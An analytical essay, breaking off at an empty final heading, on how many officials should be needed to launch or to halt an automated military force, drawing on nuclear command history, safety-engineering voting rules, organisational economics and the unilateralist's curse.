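# Authority to Stop and Authority to Launch Automated Military Forces

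## What launch authority and halt authority are

Launch authority is the right to order an armed force into use. Halt authority is the right to make the force, or some part of it, stop attacking or stand down. Armies of soldiers rarely need to separate these rights, because soldiers carry out an order step by step and a commander can change it at almost any step. In an automated force, weapons and supporting systems can find and attack targets, or carry on a whole operation, with few or no people acting along the way. A state that builds such a force has to decide in advance how many people must agree to launch it and how many it takes to stop it.

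One proposal copies stop-work authority, the industrial rule that any worker may stop a job they believe is dangerous. Any one of many officials could halt the force, but several would have to approve its use. Critics worry that a single insider, an official with genuine access and authority who is bribed, disloyal or badly mistaken, could disarm the country during a crisis. No automated force of this kind has a public record, so most of the evidence comes from nuclear forces, air defence, industry, law and history.

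Suppose two hundred drones have crossed a border under orders to destroy an enemy's mobile missile launchers. An hour in, an officer watching the video at headquarters comes to believe that the vehicles now burning are fuel trucks. The order was lawful and came from the right minister. The officer may also be wrong, since an enemy has every reason to make launchers look like trucks. If they are trucks, each minute of delay kills more drivers. If they are launchers, a stop lets them get away and fire. The rules have to settle whether that officer alone can call the drones off. (The Pentagon's term for what the officer fears is an "unintended engagement". The Federation of American Scientists reproduced the 2012 definition: force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage.)

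The case is still hypothetical, though governments are setting up the institutions that would face it. The United States plans a four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring together its drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial operation. The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the new text anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But if that forecast comes true, the person monitoring such a system would no longer start its actions, and their role would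 mainly be to stop them.

### Four acts that people call stopping

"Stopping the force" can mean at least four things, and an argument about one of them often fails for another.

An official refuses a launch by withholding agreement before any weapon moves, so no signal has to reach a drone. Wherever a launch needs the consent of every member of a group, each member already has the power to refuse, but loses it at launch.

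Aborting an attack means calling off one strike while the rest of the operation goes on. This is impossible with some weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes a next-generation air-to-air missile used where communications have failed. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator fires, and the missile then finds its own target with a computer-vision seeker. Nobody can overrule it after launch, so the only way to stop an attack with such a weapon is not to launch it.

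Pausing a force stops it attacking but leaves it in place, ready to resume. The main disadvantage is the delay, which the enemy can use. When a force stands down, the drones fly home and crews unload them. Using them again takes a new launch decision and perhaps days of work, so a traitor would prefer a stand-down to a pause.

These acts differ partly in scope, meaning how much of the force is halted: one attack, one platform, one unit, one region or everything. In the case of the fuel trucks, an officer who wrongly aborts one strike spares one launcher, but if the same officer wrongly stands down all two hundred drones, that may lose the battle. Someone can reasonably think that one person should have the power to abort a strike but that no one person should have the power to stand down the whole force.

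Halt authority depends on the order to stop reaching the drone. Horowitz notes that the American military is preparing for combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, which is one of the main reasons it wants autonomy. Designers therefore have to choose what a drone does when it loses contact. If it carries on, its commanders cannot halt it while its communications are jammed, but if it stops, the enemy can halt it by jamming them.

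### Who can launch and who can stop

Such arrangements are usually described with a k-of-n rule. Under this rule, an action happens when at least k of n authorized people call for it. Launching and halting can have different values of k and n. Real arrangements fall into four combinations, depending on whether launching and halting each take one person or several. Only some of the examples are automated weapons, and the space launch is not a use of force.

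| | One person can stop it | Stopping it takes several |
|---|---|---|
| One person can launch | Phalanx, a US Navy gun for close defence: once the ship's command has authorised its use, one operator switches the automatic mode on and can switch it off | US military operations that the president orders alone: to end one against the president's will, Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override a veto |
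| Launching takes several | Traditional American rocket launches: many teams must report ready, and one safety officer can destroy the rocket in flight | Minuteman nuclear missiles: the votes of two launch crews suffice to fire, and one dissenting crew cannot block them |

Phalanx is the closest of these to an automated force. According to Horowitz, a human normally controls the gun directly and turns on the automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft are coming in than a person can track. Ships have carried it since 1980. It defends only the ship it is on, so the worst result of wrongly halting it is roughly the loss of that ship, which is much less than what is at stake with a national force.

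A president who can launch an operation alone can also end it alone. Stopping it takes several people only when the president does not want to stop. In 2020, Congress passed a resolution to end hostilities against Iran, but President Trump vetoed it and the Senate fell short of the two-thirds vote needed to override him.

The column for one person also covers both the Phalanx console, where that person is the operator, and stop-work rules, where it can be any one of perhaps hundreds of people. Both are rules with k equal to one, but the larger group is much more likely to include somebody who notices a real mistake, and also somebody who is confused or has been bribed.

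Two further powers fall somewhere between the two columns. An override lets other people cancel a halt so that the force can proceed. Under ratification, a halt takes effect at once but ends unless a higher authority confirms it. For example, a state could let any single officer pause the drones for ten minutes and require a minister's confirmation to extend the pause.

### The always/never problem

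In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, the political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying conflict the always/never problem. Leaders want assurance that the weapons will always work when the proper authority orders their use, and that they will never go off otherwise, whether through accident, theft, or an officer acting without orders. Most measures that strengthen one assurance weaken the other. A coded lock on a warhead keeps a rogue officer from using it, but it also stops a loyal officer if the people who hold the code are dead. Giving the codes to officers in the field removes that danger but makes it possible again for a rogue officer to use the weapon.

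Halt authority serves the "never" side, because each person who can stop the force is another chance to catch a use of force that should not happen. If nobody stops such a use, the result is a missed halt. But each of those people can also block a rightful order. A halt that stops a rightful and needed use of force is a false halt, and it violates "always" whether a spy or an honest, frightened officer caused it. The possibility of a false halt can also make a threat less credible before any war begins, because an opponent who has bribed one official with halt authority may stop believing that the state will carry out the threat.

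The fit with Feaver's scheme is imperfect. His "never" is about use without proper authority, while the officer watching the trucks burn is looking at an attack that the minister did order. Locks and codes don't help when an order is genuine but doesn't match the facts. The only remedy is someone who can look at the attack itself and has the power to end it. Halt authority therefore stretches "never without authority" into something like "never by mistake", which is a good reason to want it. But it also makes "always" much harder to guarantee because, unlike checking a code, deciding that an authorised attack is mistaken takes a lot of judgment, and people's judgment fails under pressure.

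The power to stop helps "always" in at least one way. A leader can send up bombers on an uncertain warning because they can be called back, but will hesitate much longer to launch a missile that nobody can recall. For the same reason, a leader might give an automated force its launch order sooner if the force has a reliable halt.

I think the conflict described for nuclear weapons also applies to drones, and to any other weapon that must accept commands from some people and reject them from others.

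The relative importance of the two kinds of error differs between nuclear and conventional forces, however. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and one unauthorized or accidental launch could kill millions, so nuclear planners accept many obstacles to launching in order to prevent one. A conventional drone force might fight every day for months. Both kinds of error would be smaller and far more frequent, and commanders could learn from them, which nobody has been able to do with nuclear launches.

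### What the official rules require

No official text currently in effect on autonomous weapons specifies how many people are needed to stop one. The rules mostly require that it be possible to stop the weapon, and the American rules come closest to specifying who does so.

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records that Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012. The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers stopping in three places. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator, and if it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Its controls must give "trained operators" clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions.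 The directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, which include the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour.

So the operator has the switch, but the directive's policy provisions leave the ordinary chain of command to decide whether an operator may use it against a commander's wishes and whether an officer outside the unit may order its use.

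The directive requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. These officials approve a type of weapon, possibly years before anybody fires it, so their approval is not launch authority over any attack. This rule and the operator's switch therefore do not create a system in which several people must agree to launch an attack and one person can stop it.

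The directive also does not guarantee that anyone can intervene after launch. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote it, says it does not require a human in the loop. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and people can exercise that judgment entirely before launch. He gives the missile that nobody can override as an example of a weapon with enough human judgment behind it. That example is hard to reconcile with a principle about deactivating deployed systems, unless limits on the missile's flight time and search area count as the halt. Part of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous". Horowitz defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Under this definition, a weapon is autonomous if no operator needs to act, even if it has a stop button.

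The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), and no press report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December.

The memorandum shows that the administration is worried mainly about outsiders halting its systems. It orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade a military AI system, or prevent its use, without the federal government's knowledge and approval. This is the "always" demand, applied to outsiders. The memorandum contains much less about halts by insiders. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", without specifying who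 has that ability, and it requires the updated directive to respect the chain of command.

American policy has been more explicit about nuclear weapons. Horowitz quotes the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to decisions by the president "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapons employment". That sentence assigns both launch and halt authority to the president.

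The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that states join it voluntarily. Its safeguards include the ability to respond to unintended behaviour, for example by disengaging or deactivating a system. This wording is close to the Pentagon's own ethical principle. The declaration does not specify who should hold that ability or how many people should.

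The United Nations does not yet have an agreed instrument on autonomous weapons. Talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on the laws of war. In 2019 its members adopted guiding principles that place these weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control", but the principles again leave open who in that chain may stop a weapon. Since then a group of government experts has been working on a draft. According to SIPRI, the group's working characterisation covers weapons that, once activated by a person, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention.

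The convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave the experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that a binding protocol remains possible, but the conference did not agree to negotiate one. The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus among 128 parties, so any clause on who may stop an autonomous weapon would need the acceptance of the states most likely to field such weapons.

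## How the number of people changes the two kinds of error

Each additional person with halt authority makes a missed halt less likely and a false halt more likely. The size of these effects depends on how many officials hold the authority, how many must agree, and whether their mistakes have the same causes. The effects are easiest to calculate when the mistakes are independent, meaning that one official's error does not make another's more likely.

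### Independent officials

Suppose that n officials can halt the force, and that on any given day each has a probability q of wrongly calling a halt. One official makes no such call with probability 1 − q, and all n make none with probability (1 − q)^n. If any one of them may halt the force, then:

P(false halt in a day) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Now suppose the force does something it shouldn't, such as attacking fuel trucks, and each official has a probability r of noticing and calling a halt. The attack continues only if all of them fail:

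P(missed halt) = (1 − r)^n

Suppose 20 officials face a 30-day crisis, with q = 0.1% a day and r = 30%. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real values. An official with this q would wrongly halt the force about once in 1,000 days. Over 30 days, 20 officials have 600 chances to err, so the chance of at least one wrongful halt is 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%. The chance that all 20 miss a wrongful attack is 0.7^20, or about 0.08%.

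With five officials, the chance of a false halt would be 14% and the chance of a missed halt 17%. With a hundred, a false halt would be 95% likely and a missed halt practically impossible. Beyond about twenty officials, adding more prevents almost no further missed halts but continues to make a false halt more likely.

If the rules require k officials to call for a halt on the same day, the formula has to add up every way in which k or more of them could do so:

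P(at least k of n call) = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), for j from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. Setting p = q gives the daily chance of a false halt. Setting p = r gives the chance of catching a wrongful attack, and one minus that is the chance of missing it.

| Officials who must call on the same day | False halt during the 30 days | Missed halt, for each wrongful attack |
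|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 45% | 0.08% |
| 2 of 20 | 0.56% | 0.76% |
| 3 of 20 | 0.003% | 3.5% |
| 11 of 20 (a majority) | practically zero | 98% |

When a halt requires two officials, a false halt is unlikely because two of them must make a rare mistake on the same day. There are 190 possible pairs, and a given pair does this about once in a million days, so the chance of a false halt is 0.019% a day and 0.56% over the crisis. A halt is missed if nobody notices the need for it (0.08%) or if exactly one person does (0.68%), a total of 0.76%. Requiring the second signature therefore makes false halts 80 times rarer and missed halts almost ten times more common.

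Much of that improvement comes from requiring both officials to call for a halt on the same day. If the first official's call stayed valid for the whole crisis and a second could join at any time, the chance of a false halt would be about 12%. A shorter window would lower that chance, but it would also give officials who rightly want a halt less time to find each other.

The results are also very sensitive to q. If any one official may halt, the chance of a false halt is 6% when q is 0.01%, and a false halt is almost certain when q is 1%.

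### The same trade-off in safety engineering

Engineers face this problem when they design emergency shutdowns for chemical plants. They call a needless shutdown a "spurious trip" and a failure to shut down when necessary a "failure on demand". They install several sensors and choose how many must signal danger before the plant stops. The table shows the results if each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of a false alarm at a given moment, and errors are independent.

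| Sensors that must agree | Failure on demand | Spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1% | 1% |
| One of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two of two | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Real calculations also include testing and repair times. In an example from *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), by the safety consultancy Kenexis, adding a second sensor that can stop the plant on its own cuts failures on demand from 3.3% to 0.14% and doubles the rate of spurious trips. Requiring both sensors to agree results in twice as many failures on demand as using a single sensor, according to the formulas in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), which come from the main international standard.

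Two-of-three voting works as a compromise for sensors only because each one rarely misses a danger. If three officials each catch 30% of wrongful attacks and two must agree to stop one, they miss 78% of them, more than the 70% that one official would miss alone.

A rule that sets how many people it takes to stop a force also sets how many must refrain for it to continue. Lundteigen and Rausand note in their teaching slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, that a system that needs k of n votes to trip needs n − k + 1 of n to avoid a spurious trip. If any one of 20 officials may halt the force, all 20 must refrain for the operation to continue. The force can still be stopped if 19 officials fail to notice a wrongful attack, but any one official can also halt it by mistake.

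The industrial comparison has an important limit, because a stopped plant is usually safe, while a drone force that stops in the middle of a battle may be in great danger. The standard accordingly classes spurious trips as "safe failures". Even in industry, however, Ye (2020) warns in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that frequent false stops make operators lose trust in a shutdown system and may lead them to bypass it. Commanders who had been through several false halts might likewise bypass the officials who called them, and the force would then again fail to stop when it should.

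### Shared errors, bribery and delay

Twenty officials who watch the same video feed, attended the same course and read the same intelligence report do not err independently. Engineers model this by assuming that some fraction of failures has a common cause that affects every device at once. Suppose that 10% of each official's wrongful calls come from a common cause, such as a false report that reaches everyone. The chance of a false halt then rises only from 0.56% to 0.75% if the rules require two signatures, but from 0.003% to 0.3% if they require three. Requiring more signatures leaves it near 0.3%, because the common cause produces all of them.

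Shared errors do even more to weaken the case for letting any one official halt an attack. Suppose that in one of every twenty wrongful attacks, the enemy has falsified the common picture so well that no official can notice anything wrong. The chance of a missed halt then rises from 0.08% to 5.1% if any one official may halt, compared with 5.7% if two must agree. The one-person rule loses nearly all its advantage in preventing missed halts but still produces far more false halts.

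Studies of reactor shutdown systems suggest that shared causes can account for most of the risk that a system and its backup fail together. Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998), in *Reliability Study*, evaluated about 15,000 events at American Westinghouse reactors from 1984 to 1995 and estimated that the automatic shutdown would fail about once in 45,000 demands. Shared causes accounted for about 95% of that figure. The largest contributor was the simultaneous failure of two electronic cards, one in each of two systems meant to back each other up. In 1989, maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant while the plant was shut down. The 95% comes from a model built on component data, because complete failures were too rare to count, and findings about circuit cards may not apply to people. But officials probably share more causes of error than cards do, because they also talk to each other.

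In the same study, the estimated failure rate fell by about 75% when Eide and colleagues included the operator's manual shutdown, mainly because the manual signal bypasses the two cards. For an automated force, one official with a separate source of information, such as a liaison officer on the ground, may help more than ten more people at the same screen. Software makes the need for a separate source more pressing. According to a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), engineers could usually assume that common failures in older analogue systems came from slow processes such as corrosion, but they can't assume this for systems that contain software.

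People can also pass errors directly to one another. THERP, a standard method for estimating human error, has five levels of dependence between one person's action and the next, from zero to complete. The numbers for these levels are uncertain, so Yang and Park set out to revise them in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. If a worried colonel asks a captain for a second signature, the captain's chance of wrongly agreeing is surely well above one in a thousand.

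A bribed official changes the example because q is 100% for that person. If any one official may halt, the enemy is certain to get a false halt. If two must agree on the same day, the traitor can call for a halt every day and wait for one of the 19 loyal officials to make an honest mistake, which gives a 43% chance of a false halt over the crisis. A two-person rule with one traitor therefore protects about as well as a one-person rule when everyone is loyal. Requiring a third signature lowers the chance to about 0.5%. In general, b traitors turn a k-of-n rule into a (k − b)-of-(n − b) rule. Each official added to the list also gives the enemy one more person to bribe.

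Finally, getting a second official to approve a halt takes time, and a late halt still counts as a success in the formulas. If the drones destroy a fuel truck every two minutes and it takes ten minutes to find and convince a second official, they will destroy five more trucks before the halt.

### Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies

Economists have studied the same choice in companies. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compared organisations in which people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the comparison to any rule under which at least k of n members must approve a project. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy any one member can approve it. In a committee, all members evaluate the project at once, and the committee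 chooses how many approvals are needed.

If the "project" is a halt, stop-work authority is a polyarchy, because any one person can approve the halt. An officer who has to ask permission up the chain of command is in a hierarchy, because everyone must approve it. Suppose an officer and two superiors each independently catch 30% of wrongful attacks. Together they catch 66% if any of them may halt an attack, but 2.7% if all three must agree. A real hierarchy would do better than 2.7%, because the officer can show the superiors what is wrong.

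Several of Sah and Stiglitz's results carry over. The best k rises when good projects become rarer or bad ones more costly. A larger committee should require more votes, but the number should grow more slowly than the committee. If members almost never approve a bad project but often reject good ones, k should be low. The 20 officials fit this case, since each misses 70% of wrongful attacks but makes a false call on only one day in a thousand. A simple majority is best in the special case where a member's two errors are equally likely and a project chosen at random would break even.

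The two extremes, pure hierarchy and pure polyarchy, are easy to write into a regulation. But *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on this model, found that using either one is usually inefficient.

Sah and Stiglitz also considered delay. Hierarchies are slowest because each level waits for the one below, and committees are fastest because everyone evaluates at once. A committee slows down if its members have to confer. When each of 20 officials needs a minute to explain their view, a conference call takes 20 minutes, but separate calls between every pair take 380 minutes. All this assumes that people vote according to what they see, without adjusting for how they expect others to vote.

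### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning people can cause false halts, as can cowards and traitors. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows this with a model in which each of N people estimates the value of an action, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, the probability that someone takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for a false halt. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person errs 16% of the time, but among four people the chance that somebody acts is about half. The outcome depends on the most optimistic person in the group, whose estimate is likely to be too high.

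A veto can stop a rash individual, but Bostrom and colleagues apply the curse to vetoes as well. They call the case where any member of a group can "spoil" an initiative formally equivalent, "with merely the sign reversed". One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can block a resolution. If any one official can halt an automated force, the most pessimistic official decides when it stops, so the curse applies even if all the officials are loyal and competent. It also applies to a launch that needs everyone's consent.

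One remedy in the paper is for each person to raise their threshold for acting. Under its assumptions, people should act only if they estimate the value of acting to be above 0.54 when two of them could act, and above 1 when four could. An official with halt authority would ask, "If the other 19 have seen what I've seen and haven't stopped this, am I still sure?" That is good advice when the others have seen the same things, but bad advice for the only officer who can see the trucks, because that officer can't learn anything from the others' decision not to halt.

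A majority vote also does very well in the paper's model, where people are as likely to overestimate as to underestimate. But it would be disastrous for the 20 officials (last row of the first table), because most of them usually notice nothing.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, a point that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, builds on. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. They suggest that other pressures may have held unilateral action below its best level, so that the curse happened to correct for them. This matters for armed forces, which train people to obey. If officers are already too reluctant to call a halt, a rule that makes halting easy might bring them closer to the right number of halts.

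### When a one-person halt is best

A rule that lets any one official halt the force and a rule that requires two give different results only when exactly one official calls for a halt. The choice between them therefore depends on whether a lone call is more likely to be right or wrong, and on how much harm each error would do.

Let w be the probability that a given day brings a wrongful attack, M the cost of missing it, and F the cost of a false halt. Sah and Stiglitz's condition for the best k, with k set to one, then becomes:

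w × M × r(1 − r)^(n − 1) ≥ (1 − w) × F × q(1 − q)^(n − 1)

The left side is the harm that lone callers prevent when they are right, and the right side is the harm they cause when they are wrong. Suppose a wrongful attack happens on one day in thirty. With 20 officials, the one-person rule is best only if a missed halt does at least 83 times as much harm as a false one. The threshold is this high because about six of the 20 should notice a real mistake, so a lone call is probably an error. The threshold falls to 2.4 with ten officials and 0.4 with five. A group of five can therefore give each member the power to halt even if a false halt is somewhat worse than a missed one.

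The condition also has an upper limit. With 20 officials, if a missed halt is more than about 36,000 times as bad as a false one, the best k is zero, so the state should not use the force at all.

An argument that leaves out F makes one-person vetoes look better than they are. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes institutional vetoes over military uses of AI research. With the default numbers in its model, a chain of six actors has only 13% of the full ability to enforce responsibility, and a binding veto raises this to 100%. The model doesn't count the harm from a wrongly used veto.

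Bribery affects F more than q. Honest mistakes happen on random days, and many would do little damage. An enemy who controls an official will wait for the day when a halt does the most harm, so F has to include the harm from stopping the force on that day.

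## Requiring several approvals to launch

A leader can order a disastrous attack because he is deranged, has been deceived, or wants to use the force to seize or keep power. If other people must also consent, the order fails unless they share the delusion, believe the same lie or join the plot. The requirement also guards against impostors. Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, worry that an unhinged aide or a hacker could send a false order in the president's name. An official who has to confirm the order's source could catch it.

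The argument for requiring several approvals is stronger for an automated force than for an army. Soldiers who receive a mad order can question it, stall or refuse, and a leader who wants to turn an army on his own country needs thousands of them to obey. Drones attack on any valid command, so if the state wants someone to be able to refuse, that person's approval must be required before the launch.

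### How the United States orders a nuclear launch

In the American nuclear forces, by contrast, the president alone may order a launch. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists, traces this rule to August 1945. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote that nobody was to drop a third bomb on Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman later said he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use the bomb. Sole authority therefore began as a restraint on the military. Once Soviet missiles could arrive within half an hour, its defenders came to argue mainly that one person can decide quickly.

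To order a launch, the president chooses an option and gives a code that proves his identity. The Pentagon's war room turns the choice into a message of about 150 characters and can send it to the crews within a minute. Two-person rules apply only when the crews carry out the order. Crews compare codes and turn keys together, and a submarine reportedly needs four people to fire. They check whether the order is genuine, not whether it is wise. The defense secretary has no role in confirming the order, though many people believe he must, according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command.

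No official holds a legal veto, although officers must refuse an illegal order. Launch crews can't judge legality because they don't know why the order was given, so that judgment falls to the senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear operations. Robert Kehler, who once held that post, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received an unexplained order would ask the president for more information. This might well stop an order with no apparent cause, but it would help much less in a war, when a president can more easily make a legal case for a strike. Gronlund and Wright also point out in *Presidents Do Have Limits on Nuclear Use But Need More* that a legal attack can still be unwise.

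In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger tried to add a check of his own. During the impeachment hearings, President Nixon told reporters that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. Schlesinger reportedly told the country's top officers to bring "any emergency order coming from the President" to him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on it. CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, notes that he had no legal authority to intervene, and nobody knows what the officers would have done. Blair thought the instruction may have been prudent but called it an unreliable stopgap and a bad precedent.

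Informal arrangements can also take decisions away from a leader who should be making them. In October 1973, a group that included Kissinger and Schlesinger put American nuclear forces on their highest alert since the Cuban Missile Crisis while Nixon slept. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls sitting in a launch bunker in Montana that night, unaware that the president had gone to bed. A formal rule could let officials block an order but not issue one.

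War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that almost all other nuclear states claim some version of a two-person rule, and that many give a defence minister or chief of staff an important role. But Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, finds that practically every one of them concentrates launch authority in a single leader. Both can be true if the second person only authenticates or passes on the order, as in the United States. Most of the details are secret, so the reported rules and roles are weak evidence that any state really shares the decision.

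### Who else would have to agree

Most American reformers want to limit first use, meaning a nuclear attack on an enemy that has not used nuclear weapons. The Markey–Lieu bill, which its sponsors reintroduced in January 2025, would require the approval of Congress. Betts and Waxman would instead require two certifications from inside the government, partly to make a proper order more likely to be carried out, since officers who doubted it might otherwise refuse. *Unchecked and Unbalanced* (2019) supports a similar rule because the rule would give presidents political and legal cover and spare officers from deciding for themselves whether an order is legal.

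Blair would prefer to abolish first use. Failing that, he wants a group of senior legislators to vote on it. The defense secretary would then have to confirm that first use serves national security, and the attorney general would have to confirm that it is legal. Gronlund (2025), in *Modify the US Policy of Sole Authority to Launch Nuclear Weapons*, goes further and would give two elected officials a veto over retaliation as well as first use.

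| Proposal | Who must agree with the president | Uses covered | If an attack is under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey–Lieu bill | Congress | First use | The president may answer a nuclear attack alone |
| Betts and Waxman | The defense secretary certifies that the order is genuine, and the attorney general that it is legal | First use | The requirement does not apply |
| Blair | Senior legislators, then the defense secretary and the attorney general | First use | The president decides alone, but no longer launches before enemy warheads land |
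| Gronlund | The vice president and the Speaker of the House | Any use | The vetoes still apply, but the president can decide alone if the others are out of reach |

Knight-Boyle reviews and rejects several such proposals. She argues that a veto for unelected officials would be undemocratic and probably unconstitutional, and that a defense secretary whom the president appointed is unlikely to stand up to him. She concludes that sole authority may be the best available system as long as nuclear weapons exist, which she considers a reason to eliminate them.

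Gronlund's point about appointees matters even more for a force that a leader could use at home, because a usurper would dismiss a disloyal minister before giving the order. Her choice of the Speaker partly solves this problem, since the president can't dismiss the Speaker, who may also belong to the other party. But an approver that independent may also block a necessary launch for partisan reasons.

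The exceptions for an attack under way leave a bigger gap. They save time, but they also allow a launch without the usual approvals when a leader wrongly believes that an attack has begun. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call one night reporting 220 Soviet missiles on their way, then another reporting 2,200. He was about to call Carter when he learned it was a false alarm, which Blair attributes to a defective computer chip. Under Betts and Waxman's rule, Carter could have treated the alarm as an enemy attack and launched without either certificate. If an automated force has a similar exception, somebody other than the leader should have to confirm that the attack is real.

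### Delay, death and delegation

If Russian missiles were on their way, the president would have about six minutes to decide whether to launch. Gronlund argues that this is enough time to include two more people in the decision. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already tracks everyone in the line of succession, so the Pentagon could brief the vice president and the Speaker at the same time as the president.

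According to Blair, key advisers often failed to join the emergency call in time during exercises and real missile alerts in roughly the decade before 2018, and sometimes none joined in time. If each of two approvers independently had an 80% chance of joining, both would join only 64% of the time. In the other 36% of emergencies, a rule that strictly required both approvals would prevent any launch, while a rule with Gronlund's fallback could leave the president to decide alone. Blair doubts that requiring more approvals would help in any case, because the approvers would have the same few minutes and the same incomplete information. He would rather build forces and communications that can survive a first strike, so that nobody has to decide before the warheads land.

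An enemy might also kill an approver, or cut off their communications, to prevent a launch. Wellerstein suggests that the rule could then revert to a single decider, which would remove much of the enemy's incentive to attack approvers. But a usurper could exploit this fallback by making the other approvers unreachable himself. To prevent that, the power to declare them unreachable would have to belong to someone he doesn't control.

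The usual remedy for a vulnerable leader has been to delegate launch authority in advance. In 1959, President Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they had no time or means to reach him. Senior commanders then passed this authority down to mid-ranking generals and admirals, according to Blair, and copies of the launch codes spread through the military. From 1957 to 1968, standing orders code-named Furtherance provided for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, whether or not China had taken part. President Johnson changed the orders after every adviser at an October 1968 meeting recommended it, and later presidents withdrew the remaining delegations.

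Requiring several approvers would strengthen the temptation to delegate launch authority, because an enemy could block a launch by preventing any one of them from responding. With an automated force, the state could delegate to software, for instance by programming drones to attack if headquarters goes silent. The drones could then attack during a war without any of the approvals required in peacetime.

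Much of this pressure comes from the speed of nuclear missiles. A state that plans to send drones across a border will often have hours or days to collect approvals, and it may be able to recall the drones after launch. But it would launch drones far more often than nuclear missiles, and the approvers would have to decide exactly what they were approving.

### Many approvers over Kosovo

In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to end the repression in Kosovo. The alliance acts by consensus, so all 19 members had to accept the campaign. The American, British and French governments also reviewed sensitive targets, and France objected to some, including bridges in Belgrade. Michael Short, the American general who ran the air campaign, complained afterwards that he would have struck the leadership in Belgrade on the first night.

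It is hard to say whether the delays made the war longer, because a faster campaign might have split the alliance. NATO's experience shows that people can share control over individual targets for weeks when the enemy has little ability to strike back. Approving each target would not work for drones that find their own, because no government can review a truck that a drone discovered ten seconds ago. The approvers would have to agree in advance on an area, a period and a class of targets, so they would be consenting to attacks on targets that none of them had seen.

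Having many reviewers also did not prevent an American bomber from mistakenly hitting the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May, killing three people. The CIA had proposed the target because it believed the building was a Yugoslav arms agency. Later reviewers relied on databases that also had the embassy in the wrong place, so their checks added little to the first one. One intelligence officer doubted the location and called colleagues about it, but the strike went ahead.

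### When approvers rely on one another

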